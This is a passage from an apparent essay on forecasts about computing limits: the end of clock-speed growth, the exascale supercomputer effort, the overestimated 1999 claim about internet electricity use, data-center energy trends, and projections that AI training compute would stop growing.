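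Later that year, Intel also canceled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and its chief executive, Craig Barrett, apologized in front of 4,000 people at a conference. One of its marketing managers described the decision as a trade-off between performance and power and said "It was not that we couldn't get there", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*. His claim is plausible, though he had an interest in making it. Because of leakage, each further gain in speed took so much power that customers were better off with something else, even though 4 gigahertz was physically possible. Intel's rival AMD ran into the same problem, and Naffziger (2006), in *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, showed frequencies leveling off near 4 gigahertz.

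Much of the growth in *single-thread performance*, the speed at which a processor works through one sequence of instructions, also ended. By Gelsinger's figures, processor performance grew 75-fold in the 1990s, or about 54% a year. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on computer design, put the rate at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% until 2011 and 12% until 2015. Performance doubles in 20 months at 52% a year, but takes six years to double at 12%.

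### More processors instead of faster ones

Transistors kept shrinking, so designers used the extra ones to put several processors, or *cores*, on each chip. Gelsinger had argued for this in 2001. Doubling a core's area gives only about 1.4 times the performance, while two separate cores can do nearly twice the work. Engineers call the first pattern Pollack's rule.

The power formula also favors many slow cores. If a designer lowers both voltage and frequency by 20%, switching power falls to 0.8³, or about half, of its original level. Two such cores use roughly as much power as one at full speed and do 1.6 times the work, if the software can divide the job between them. A program that must run 5% of its work in sequence can never run more than 20 times faster than on one core, however many cores it uses. In 2001, Gelsinger said that few applications could make much use of parallel hardware.

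Graphics processors (GPUs) carry the idea much further, with thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different numbers. Kogge and Dally found in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (2022) that the clock speeds of supercomputer processors had been essentially flat since 2008 and that GPUs ran at lower clock speeds than ordinary processors. GPUs were still faster overall because they did far more calculations in each step.

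Designers also saved power by calculating with shorter numbers. The circuitry for multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A standard 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and the usual 16-bit format has 11, so multiplying the shorter numbers takes about one twenty-third as much circuitry. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second or about 990 trillion 16-bit ones.

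### Why neural networks gained most

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called *matrices*. Each number in the result is a separate sum of products, so thousands of arithmetic units can calculate different numbers at the same time, and very little of the work has to happen in sequence.

Large matrix multiplications also reuse their data. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations on two million inputs, so each input is used in 1,000 multiplications. This reuse saves a lot of time and energy, because moving a byte from memory takes orders of magnitude more of both than calculating with it, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021). The advantage is smaller when a language model writes text for a single user,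 because it has to read all its weights for every token.

Neural networks also work with numbers stored in fewer bits, because training adjusts a network in many small, noisy steps and rounding errors mostly add a little more noise. In many physical simulations these errors build up, so scientists still need 64-bit numbers.

Kogge and Dally compared two supercomputer tests. One solves equations with dense matrices. The other solves similar equations whose matrices are mostly zeros, so the machine has to fetch 8 to 10 bytes from memory for every operation. Supercomputers are far less energy-efficient on the second test and have improved more slowly on it. Training a neural network is closer to the first. Neural network developers benefited from a change that the chip industry had made for other reasons. Kogge and Dally list machine learning and short-number arithmetic among the developments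 that supercomputer experts missed in 2008.

### The exascale supercomputer

A group of experts under Peter Kogge studied whether heat and power would stop supercomputers from getting faster, as they had stopped clock speeds from rising. In 2008, the fastest machine, Roadrunner, performed about 10^15 calculations a second. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had asked the group whether a machine a thousand times faster, an *exascale* computer, could be built by 2015 and run on 20 megawatts.

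The group concluded that it was not possible with the technology then in sight. Al Geist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory recalls that a machine built from existing parts would have drawn more than 600 megawatts and cost over $600 million a year in electricity. By Kogge's account, the group's best design, made from scratch with 166 million cores, still needed 67 megawatts, though Geist remembers a figure of more than 150 for an optimized design. Kogge expected machines that evolved from existing designs to reach the goal in "at best 2020ish". According to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*, the report shocked the field, and Geist says there was serious concern in 2009 that exascale might be impossible.

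The US Department of Energy then aimed to have an exascale machine by 2018 (*Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, workshop report). It spent more than $300 million over eight years on six companies working towards the 20-megawatt goal. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first exascale machine in May 2022, at 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 × 10^18 calculations a second (Kothe, 2023, *Exascale Reflections*). Kogge and Dally give its efficiency as 52.2 billion calculations a second per watt, so it drew about 21 megawatts. It met the goal of 20 megawatts per exaflop, but arrived seven years after the first target date and four years after the second.

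That delay was due to limits on power and spending as well as physics. Summit, a supercomputer from 2018, was about as efficient as the clean-sheet design of 2008. Kogge and Dally calculate that a version of Summit 6.7 times larger would have reached an exaflop in 2018 at about 67 megawatts. The Department of Energy could have had its machine on time if it had accepted more than three times the planned power and paid for the extra hardware. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* gives the planners' assumptions as less than 20 megawatts and less than $200 million, which were limits on what a public laboratory could run and afford. AI companies set higher budgets, and the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 drew up to 27 megawatts.

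The 2008 group correctly expected flat clock speeds, large numbers of simple cores and stacked memory. It was too pessimistic about cooling. It allowed 120 kilowatts per cabinet, but Frontier's water-cooled cabinets can handle up to 400, and engineers learned to cool single chips of 500 watts. DARPA had wanted a thousandfold gain in memory and data movement as well as in calculation, but Frontier fell far short of that. Kogge and Dally conclude that it achieved the exascale goals only for work that depends mainly on arithmetic.

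### Slower gains per joule

Computations per joule used to double about every 18 months, a trend called *Koomey's law* after the researcher Jonathan Koomey. The encyclopedia article *Dennard scaling* attributes this trend to Moore's law and Dennard's rules combined. The gains slowed when voltage stopped falling. Koomey later found that efficiency at full load had doubled only about every 2.6 years since 2000. That rate gives a 14-fold gain over a decade, compared with 100-fold at the earlier rate.

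The largest supercomputers did somewhat better. Their energy per calculation fell more than 100-fold between Roadrunner and Frontier, which means their efficiency doubled about every two years. Part of this gain came from moving the arithmetic to GPUs, a one-time change. AI developers have also gained from using shorter numbers, but they can't keep doing this for long, because four halvings reduce a 16-bit format to a single bit.

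Kogge and Dally expect the energy of a 64-bit operation to fall from about 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 2 or 3. A machine a thousand times faster than Frontier would then use 2 to 3 gigawatts for arithmetic, not counting the power needed to move data. They consider such a machine infeasible and expect further progress to come from chips specialized for particular tasks.

### Landauer's limit

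Physics sets a minimum that lies far below these figures. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

energy = kT ln 2

as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The 10 picojoules of a 64-bit operation are more than three billion times as much.

The usable room for improvement is much smaller than that, because one such operation switches many bits and each switch has to be reliable. *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues, 2003) models a switch as an electron behind an energy barrier. Heat pushes the electron over the barrier with probability e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. At exactly Landauer's energy, that probability is one half, so the switch can't store anything. Lowering it to one in 10^20 takes about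 66 times as much energy. If a 64-bit operation involves 10,000 switching events, which is only a rough guess, the room for improvement is about 5,000-fold. Efficiency that doubled every 2.6 years would use it up in about 32 years, but the three- to fivefold gain that Kogge and Dally foresee would use very little of it.

Zhirnov and colleagues argued that the difficulty of removing heat would limit chipmakers long before they reached this minimum. The smallest switch in their model is about a nanometer wide. Such switches, packed as tightly as possible and running at full speed, would produce 5 to 10 megawatts of heat per square centimeter. Researchers had removed 790 watts per square centimeter in an experiment by forcing water through tiny channels in silicon, and Zhirnov and colleagues put the practical limit at several hundred. The densest possible chip would therefore produce thousands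 of times more heat than known cooling methods could remove.

Refrigeration doesn't help in this model, because the refrigerator uses more energy than the colder switch saves. Designers would have to choose between packing switches closely and running them fast. Intel faced a version of that choice a year after the paper appeared.

The argument covers only switches that move electrons over a barrier and turn the energy into heat each time. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that avoided erasure could in principle use less energy. *Bennett clocking of quantum dot cellular automata* describes one such scheme, in which a circuit keeps its intermediate results until the calculation is finished, then undoes them in reverse order. Commercial AI chips still use ordinary transistors, which turn their switching energy into heat.

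## The forecast that the internet would use half of US electricity

In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", an article by its columnist Peter Huber and the technology analyst Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet used 290 terawatt-hours a year, or about 8% of American electricity, and that all computers and chips together used 13%. They expected computing to use half of the grid's output within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory soon found that the 8% estimate was about eight times too high and the 13% estimate about four times too high. Data centers used only 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, but their consumption has grown fast since about 2017, largely because of AI.

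Huber and Mills misjudged how much electricity the internet used in 1999 and how fast that use would grow, whereas the experts who predicted the end of optical lithography had misjudged the limit of a technology.

### The claim and its sponsor

*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins 1999) reprints the article along with their emails about it. Lovins, of the Rocky Mountain Institute, is a longtime advocate of energy efficiency. Huber and Mills wrote that a typical PC and its accessories needed 1,000 watts and that the average user was online for 12 hours a week, which they said implied about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. (It actually comes to 624.) They then added the servers, routers and other machines that each PC relied on, and the electricity needed to manufacture everything. They estimated that moving two megabytes of data took a pound of coal.

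Huber and Mills also wrote that a billion PCs would create demand equal to the total electric capacity of the United States, but they had confused power capacity with electricity use. The claim could only be true if people switched on all the PCs at once. At 1,000 kilowatt-hours each, the PCs would use 1,000 TWh a year, less than a third of what Americans then consumed.

The forecast of half of US electricity doesn't fit the article's other numbers either. Huber and Mills put the growth of total electricity consumption at about 3% a year, or 34% over ten years. Even if computing had accounted for all of that growth, its share would have risen only from 13% to 35%. To reach half while other uses stayed the same, total consumption would have needed to grow by almost 6% a year. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* (2001) points out that Huber and Mills gave no supporting documentation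 for the jump to 50%, and that another version of the forecast was 30 to 50% in two decades.

Mills set out the calculation at greater length in *The Internet Begins with Coal*, a report published by the Greening Earth Society, where he was science advisor. The Western Fuels Association, a consortium of electric utilities and coal-mining companies, had created the society, which argued that more carbon dioxide in the air was good for people and nature. Mills told Lovins that the society sponsored "one aspect" of the research. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which promoted efficient office equipment through its Energy Star program, paid for part of Berkeley Lab's critical response. Researchers could measure how many watts a PC uses, regardless of who funded either side.

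### Berkeley Lab's corrections

*Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, December 1999) examined each item in Mills's total. Mills had multiplied the number of devices by the power each used and the hours it ran. The Berkeley team kept this method but replaced his inputs.

| Equipment | Mills (TWh a year) | Corrected (TWh a year) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
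| Mainframes at web companies | 72 | 5.5 | 250 kilowatts each becomes 19.2 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | 4 million at 1,500 watts becomes 0.8 million at 300 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Assumed power replaced by electricity per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 1,000 watts becomes 200, with fewer hours |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 1,000 watts becomes 200, with fewer hours |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 1,000 watts becomes 300 |
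| Local network routers | 8 | 0.4 | 1,000 watts becomes 50 |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 1,500 kilowatt-hours per PC becomes 300 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The largest correction concerned mainframes, the big computers that companies used for central tasks. Mills took their number from an industry count of every computer that cost more than $350,000. But he assumed that each one drew 125 kilowatts, close to what Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer drew with about 600 processors, and then doubled that to account for cooling. The IBM mainframe he cited as an example was rated at a maximum of about 6.4 kilowatts. Koomey and colleagues halved this to estimate typical use, multiplied the result by four to include attached equipment, and added 50% for cooling.

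For web servers, Mills had counted websites instead of machines, but one server can host many sites. The Berkeley team guessed five per server, which was probably cautious, because a provider they later visited had hundreds on each machine. They also cut the power per server to a fifth of what Mills had assumed. Together, the two corrections implied that Mills's figure for web servers was 25 times too high.

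Mills's figure of 1,000 watts for a PC mattered most to the public argument. According to American Scientist, his footnote cited an online tool that gave 205 watts for the setup he described, and he attributed the remaining roughly 800 watts to devices elsewhere on the network that he had not otherwise counted. Koomey and colleagues looked for such devices on their own network and found that they used only tens of watts per computer. They measured a 500-megahertz PC at about 40 watts and a typical monitor at 90.

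Some confusion came from the label on the back of the machine, which gives the *rated power*, the most that the power supply could draw. Electronic equipment typically uses a third to a half of that. Brian Hayes, who wrote the American Scientist article, added up the ratings in his home office and got 2,400 watts, but his electricity bills showed that the entire house averaged 868. With a meter, he found that his equipment usually drew 150 to 170 watts while he worked.

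The memo presented its figures as preliminary, and some rested on thin evidence. For example, surveys of time online ranged from two to 12 hours a week, and the memo used seven for typical users. But its figures were generally rounded in Mills's favor, and Koomey later concluded that even its figure for office PCs was almost twice as high as it should have been.

*Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) gave a fuller count, estimating that all American office and network equipment used 74 TWh, whatever people used it for. Including telephone exchanges raised the total to 86 TWh, or 2.6% of national electricity use. Manufacturing the equipment added at most another 21 TWh, for a total of up to 3.2%. According to Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*, a later study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little supported these results.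 The government's Energy Information Administration gave 1.6% for computers alone, though it counted printers and network equipment inconsistently.

### Mills's defense

Mills defended his numbers before a House subcommittee in February 2000. He said he had only wanted a "ballpark estimate", like working out the size of a stadium crowd from the number of hot dogs sold. He argued that the important measure was energy used over the year, and that his figure of 750 kilowatt-hours for an internet PC was close to the 650 that Berkeley Lab itself had published for a PC and printer.

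Koomey replied that the figure of 650 kilowatt-hours was based on one laser printer per PC, when 10 to 20 office workers usually shared one. With a shared printer, the figure fell to about 425. That still included everything people did on the PC, whereas Mills had attributed only about a third of office hours to the internet. Counting only that third, Berkeley Lab's figure was 140 kilowatt-hours, less than a fifth of Mills's.

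Mills also complained that his critics wouldn't give their own estimate for the internet. Koomey refused because he saw no sound way to divide a PC's electricity between browsing and everything else. His refusal looked evasive in February, but the full count a few months later made a separate estimate for the internet unnecessary. If all computing and telephone equipment used 3.2% of US electricity, the internet could not have been using 8%.

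National statistics also suggested that Mills's estimate was too high. Retail electricity sales grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995, then by 2.1% a year as the internet took off. At the slower rate, sales rose by roughly 200 TWh between 1995 and 1998, well below the 290 TWh that Mills attributed to the internet. Some of the equipment he counted predated 1995, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but other uses would have had to fall for his estimate to be right.

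Mills's argument from history was stronger. Energy analysts in 1980 and 1981 had predicted that American electricity demand would barely grow, because households already had most of the appliances they wanted and new ones used less power. Demand had since risen by nearly 60%. Mills expected new uses of computing to outpace efficiency gains in the same way. Koomey called the old forecasts irrelevant. They had no bearing on how much power a PC used, but they did show that people who studied efficiency could underestimate demand.

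The two sides also disagreed about indirect effects. Joseph Romm, a former US energy official, argued that the internet saved energy overall, because online shopping needs fewer warehouses and people who work from home drive less. Mills answered that Americans were flying and driving more than ever. Hayes noted that both could be right, since the internet might save gasoline and still increase demand for electricity.

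### How the forecast spread, and the overbuilding around 2000

The numbers spread much more widely than the corrections. American Scientist found them repeated in USA Today, the Wall Street Journal, an engineering magazine and testimony before several congressional committees. George W. Bush quoted the 8% in a speech on energy during his 2000 presidential campaign. That September, Huber and Mills wrote in the Wall Street Journal that a Palm Pilot handheld organizer used as much electricity as a refrigerator when its share of the network was included. When California had rolling blackouts the following winter, news reports partly blamed Silicon Valley's computers.

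It is much less clear whether anyone built power plants because of the forecast. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, asserts that top officials believed such claims and that "hundreds of unneeded power plants were built". He gives the forecast as half the nation's electricity by 2020, which matches the two-decade version better than the one in Forbes. Lovins was one of Mills's main opponents, and the timing alone doesn't show that the forecast led to the construction, because power companies could also have been reacting to the California blackouts.

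The link to the overbuilding of fiber-optic networks is weaker still. When Mills testified, he could already point to hundreds of thousands of miles of new fiber, so his forecast can't have started that boom. The forecast and the boom both depended on very high expectations of internet traffic. Huber and Mills wrote that traffic was doubling every three months, or increasing 16-fold a year.

Some of Mills's allies later claimed he had been right. *Mark Mills* (Lewis, 2009) cites as evidence a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy. The report found that electronics used close to 15% of household electricity and that this use had grown by about 7% a year since 1990. But the 15% included televisions, DVD players and game consoles. Households use about a third of American electricity, so 15% of household use would be about 5% of the total.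 Lewis declined to say whether the original 8% was correct.

### From rapid growth to a plateau

American data centers' electricity use did grow quickly at first, roughly doubling between 2000 and 2005, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The report cites the EPA's 2007 report to Congress, which put the total for 2006 at 61 TWh, or 1.5% of national consumption. At the pace of those earlier years, data centers would have used about 185 TWh in 2014, but Berkeley Lab's latest estimate for that year is about 60 TWh.

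Many forecasters missed this change because they inferred electricity use from internet traffic. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) gives a 2015 paper by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler as a leading example. Such studies scale up an older estimate of electricity use in line with traffic or investment. Several suggested that data centers' global electricity use had doubled since 2010, and some projected that it would triple or quadruple within another decade.

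Data traffic is a poor guide to electricity use because new equipment can carry far more data on the same power. The Forbes article itself mentioned a Cisco router that handled 16 times as much data as its predecessor without using more electricity. In 2000, the manager of a Californian telephone exchange told Koomey that its data traffic was doubling or quadrupling every year, but its electricity use had not grown in five years.

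Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, instead counted the world's equipment and estimated how much electricity each type used. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, summarizes the results:

| | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Applications running (compute instances) | 6.5 times as many |
| Data traffic | 11 times as much |
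| Storage capacity | 26 times as much |
| Physical servers | 30% more |
| Electricity use | 194 to 205 TWh, or 6% more |

The study counted *compute instances*, each of which is roughly one application running as if it had a computer to itself. Reports of the study often say that computing grew by 550%, but that figure measures growth in instances rather than calculations, and an instance in 2018 may have done more work than one in 2010.

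Total energy use stayed flat because two large changes happened to cancel out. The number of instances grew by about 26% a year, while the energy used per instance fell by about 20% a year. If energy per instance had fallen by only 10% a year, total use would have grown by about 14% a year and nearly tripled by 2018. In Malthus's terms, efficiency had almost kept pace with demand, and a modest slowdown in efficiency gains was enough to end the balance.

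### Which savings could happen only once

Most of the saving came from *virtualization*, software that lets one server run many applications as though each had its own machine. Older servers drew almost as much power when idle as when busy, so spreading work thinly across many of them wasted electricity. Suppose ten servers each do 10% of the work they could, and an idle server draws 80% of its maximum power. Each of the ten then draws about 82% of its maximum. One fully loaded server could do the same work with about an eighth of the electricity.

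Between 2010 and 2018, operators cut the number of servers per application to a fifth, so a 6.5-fold increase in applications required only 30% more servers. Servers can't run above 100% of their capacity, so further gains shrink as they get busier.

Operators also used less electricity for cooling. Engineers measure this with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a data center's total electricity divided by the part that reaches its computing equipment. The global average PUE fell by 25% over the same eight years. If each server had used as much electricity as before, the lower PUE would have outweighed the 30% increase in servers, and total use would have fallen by about 2%. Total use rose by 6%, so electricity for computing equipment must have grown by about 9% per server.

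PUE can't fall below 1, the value at which all of a site's electricity reaches the computers. Mytton reports in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* that the average dropped from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.58 in 2023 but has been flat for the last few years. Removing all the remaining overhead would save about 37% of a typical site's electricity, but demand growth at the rate of the 2010s would use up that saving in less than three years.

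Much of the improvement in virtualization and cooling came from companies moving applications from their own server rooms to the large data centers of cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. This too is mostly a one-time gain, since a company can't repeat the move once its applications are in the cloud.

Improvements in the equipment itself can continue for longer. Between 2010 and 2018, the energy intensity of servers fell to a quarter of its earlier level, and the energy used per unit of storage fell to almost a tenth. These gains depend on better chips and drives, so they slow when chips improve more slowly. Koomey and his co-authors thought that the efficiency measures available in 2018 could offset one more doubling of demand. At 26% growth a year, demand would double in three years. Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that demand, particularly from AI, might begin to outpace efficiency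 in the coming decade.

### Disagreement about the global total

Other researchers doubt that global use was so low. In *How much energy do data centers use?*, Mytton describes a review of 258 estimates from 46 publications. He and a co-author found only two research groups with credible global models, Masanet's and one at the Borderstep Institute in Germany. A version of the article gives estimates for 2020 of 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Borderstep.

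Such a gap also affects estimates of how fast data centers' electricity use has grown. The IEA's more recent figures imply about 415 TWh in 2024, which is more than double Masanet's number for four years earlier but only about 4% above Borderstep's. Companies rarely publish what their data centers consume, so researchers have to work from equipment sales and assumptions about how hard the machines run. Comparisons over time are more reliable when one team applies the same method to every year, as Berkeley Lab has for the United States.

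### The end of the plateau

Berkeley Lab's American figures show a clear change:

| Year | Data centers' electricity use | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | About 60 TWh a year | |
| 2018 | 76 TWh | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4% |

Electricity use by US data centers grew about 7% a year on average from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. Shehabi and colleagues date the change to 2017, when the number of servers started to rise again and servers with AI chips became common enough to affect total electricity use. They say the rapid growth in AI servers was the main reason electricity use more than doubled between 2017 and 2023.

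The older savings help less with this kind of work. A training run already keeps its chips busy for weeks, so putting several applications on one machine saves little. Developers also tend to train in large, modern data centers, where there is less energy left to save on cooling. AI chips are becoming more efficient, but developers have bought so many that total electricity use has still risen, partly through the rebound effect.

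Global data center electricity use has turned upward as well. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts it at 485 TWh for 2025. That was 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, while global electricity demand grew by 3%. Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, reports from the same research that AI-focused data centers used 50% more.

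### What was wrong and what was early

Huber and Mills were wrong about 1999, and the error was too large to fix with better definitions. Their ten-year forecast was also wrong. They expected demand to outpace efficiency gains immediately, but by about 2010, near the end of the forecast period, American data centers' electricity use had almost stopped growing.

Their general expectation that computing would become an important new source of electricity demand was early. The growth in that demand since 2017 supports Mills's warning that efficiency would not hold it down forever, and his critics dismissed too quickly the earlier forecasts that had made the opposite mistake. But the growth came from chips and uses that neither side had discussed, not from the desktop PCs, web servers and telephone exchanges that made up most of his total.

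Data centers' 4.4% share of US electricity is still only about half the share Mills gave for the internet in 1999, although his figure also included home and office PCs, telephone equipment and manufacturing. If the share kept growing as it did between 2018 and 2023, it would reach half in the late 2030s, almost thirty years after the date in Forbes. That calculation extends a short trend, as the failed traffic forecasts did, so it is more useful for showing how early Huber and Mills were than for predicting demand. A utility that had built for their forecast in 1999 would have waited about 18 years for substantial growth to begin.

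## Forecasts that AI training runs would stop growing

According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Several researchers calculated that such growth would soon become unaffordable. They were right that the pace couldn't last, but growth slowed to four- or fivefold a year and did not stop. Researchers have since studied which input will run short first. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI expected it to be electricity, followed by chips. By late 2026, the companies building AI data centers were also spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

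### The trend of 2018

OpenAI plotted the computation used to train 15 AI systems. The earliest was AlexNet, an image classifier trained in 2012 on two graphics processors for five to six days. OpenAI multiplied the chips' rated speed by the training time, assumed the chips averaged a third of that speed, and got about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. A direct count of the network's operations gave almost the same result. Training AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go, took 300,000 times as much computation. At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, the increase would have been sevenfold.

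Better chips supplied part of this growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most large runs used one to eight processors until 2014, and 10 to 100 over the next two years. Ten times as many chips cost about ten times as much, so OpenAI expected cost to end this kind of growth eventually. It still thought that "absolute limits remain far away", because the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But at tenfold growth a year, a $5 million purchase reaches $1 trillion in 5.3 years unless prices fall. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the trend would quickly become unaffordable.

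### The compute needed to cut error rates

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, asked how much accuracy the extra compute had bought. They searched 1,058 papers on tasks such as image recognition and translation, and fitted a curve to the results:

compute needed ∝ (1 / error rate)^α

Theory suggests that compute must grow at least with the fourth power of the reduction in error, which means α is at least 4. In the networks considered, the number of adjustable parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of training examples. Compute grows with the product of the two, and so with the square of the number of examples. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the examples and 16 times the compute.

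The published results looked worse. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, α was about 9 when the team counted operations in each network, and about 14 when they estimated compute from the hardware and the running time. The best error rate in their data was 11.5%. The compute needed to reach 5% depends enormously on which exponent is right:

| α | Extra compute to cut the error from 11.5% to 5% |
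|---|---|
| 4 (theoretical minimum) | 28 times |
| 9 (from operations in the network) | 1,800 times |
| 14 (from hardware and running time) | 116,000 times |

Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching a 5% error rate would take about 100,000 times more compute and cost $100 billion, a projection that matches the highest exponent. An error rate of 1% would have cost 10^20 dollars, about a million times the world's annual output. They also tried an exponential curve, which fitted the data about as well but put the cost of reaching 5% at 10^19 dollars, 100 million times the first estimate. The data could show diminishing returns, but not how fast returns would diminish beyond the range already tried.

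Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that developers would have to find much more efficient methods or see performance stagnate. Like Borkar's projection of a 2,000-watt processor, theirs described what would happen if nothing changed. It also assumed that developers would keep using more compute to improve accuracy on the same narrow tests, where each remaining error is harder to remove than the last. Developers instead put most of the new compute into language models, which they can sell for many different tasks.

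### When one run would cost as much as US output

The best-known forecast of when the trend would end is in *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's trend and calculated its cost at the rates Google charged to rent its AI chips. At those rates, one petaFLOPS-day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, cost $450.

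At the end of 2021, a training run following the trend would have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. US national output, growing 3% a year, would be about $26 trillion in mid-2026, or 58,000 times as much. Doubling every 3.4 months, the cost of a run would grow that much in 54 months (15.8 doublings) and pass US output in June 2026.

Cheaper compute hardly changed the projected date, because g in the formula for the time to a ceiling was so large that any realistic h made little difference. If the amount of compute a dollar bought doubled every four years, the date moved to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. For chips, Lohn and Musser guessed that 35 million AI processors reached data centers each year, and calculated that by December 2025 a single run would need all of them for three years. If their guess was ten times too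 low, the date moved by only one year.

They regarded such a run as highly unlikely. They forecast that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, and that growth would probably slow rather than stop abruptly. There was already good evidence of a break. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train, compared with 20,000 on the trend. A 2021 post entitled *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings.

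### The record of training compute

Growth then picked up again, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, or doubled every five to six months. The table compares some well-known systems with the 2018 trend, extended from Lohn and Musser's figures.

| System | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | 2018 trend at its release |
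|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^29 |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has the largest published estimate of training compute. It used about a thousandth of the compute that training runs would have reached if the 2018 trend had continued, so the pessimists were right that growth would slow. But it used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is a little more than fourfold growth a year for five years. Lohn and Musser had expected progress in this period to depend more on better algorithms and specialized applications.

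They thought traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They estimated that a model with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which probably took about half that much compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later judged that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. It was right that the growth rate had fallen since 2020, but Grok 4, released about two years after GPT-4, used 25 times as much compute.

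The slower rate is easier to sustain because less of it comes from increased spending. In 2024, Epoch estimated that spending on training runs was growing about 2.5 times a year, while the amount of compute a dollar could buy doubled every two years. Together these give growth of about 3.5 times a year, most of the fourfold trend. Before 2018, budgets were so small that researchers could multiply them by far more than 2.5 a year, but no one could keep doing that once a run cost many millions of dollars.

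Training compute doesn't rise with every new model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 in 2025 than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. Developers can improve models in other ways, so a smaller training run doesn't necessarily mean that resources are scarce. There are no comparable public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the fourfold trend still holds. The evidence since 2025 comes from spending, chip sales and data centers.

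### Four ceilings for 2030

Unlike the earlier forecasts, Epoch's 2024 study estimated the supply of each input in 2030 and then worked out the largest training run that supply would allow. It assumed that the run would last two to nine months and that one developer could get only part of the supply.

| Ceiling | Supply available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
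| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (delays that more chips can't remove) | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |
| All four together | | About 2 × 10^29 |

The combined estimate is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It also matches the existing trend. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and growing fourfold each year would bring them to 2 × 10^29 by 2030. Epoch therefore concluded that growth could continue until 2030, but its central estimate left little room for growth after that.

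Power was the tightest limit, since a training run that kept to the trend would need around 6 gigawatts and one site would probably offer no more than 5. The chip estimate depended mainly on packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers were expanding by 30% to 100% a year. The data estimate had the widest range, more than 3,000-fold. Developers can also train on images and video, but nobody knows how much text an image is worth to a model. Epoch's researchers considered values from 2 to 290 tokens per image and used 22 as a central guess.

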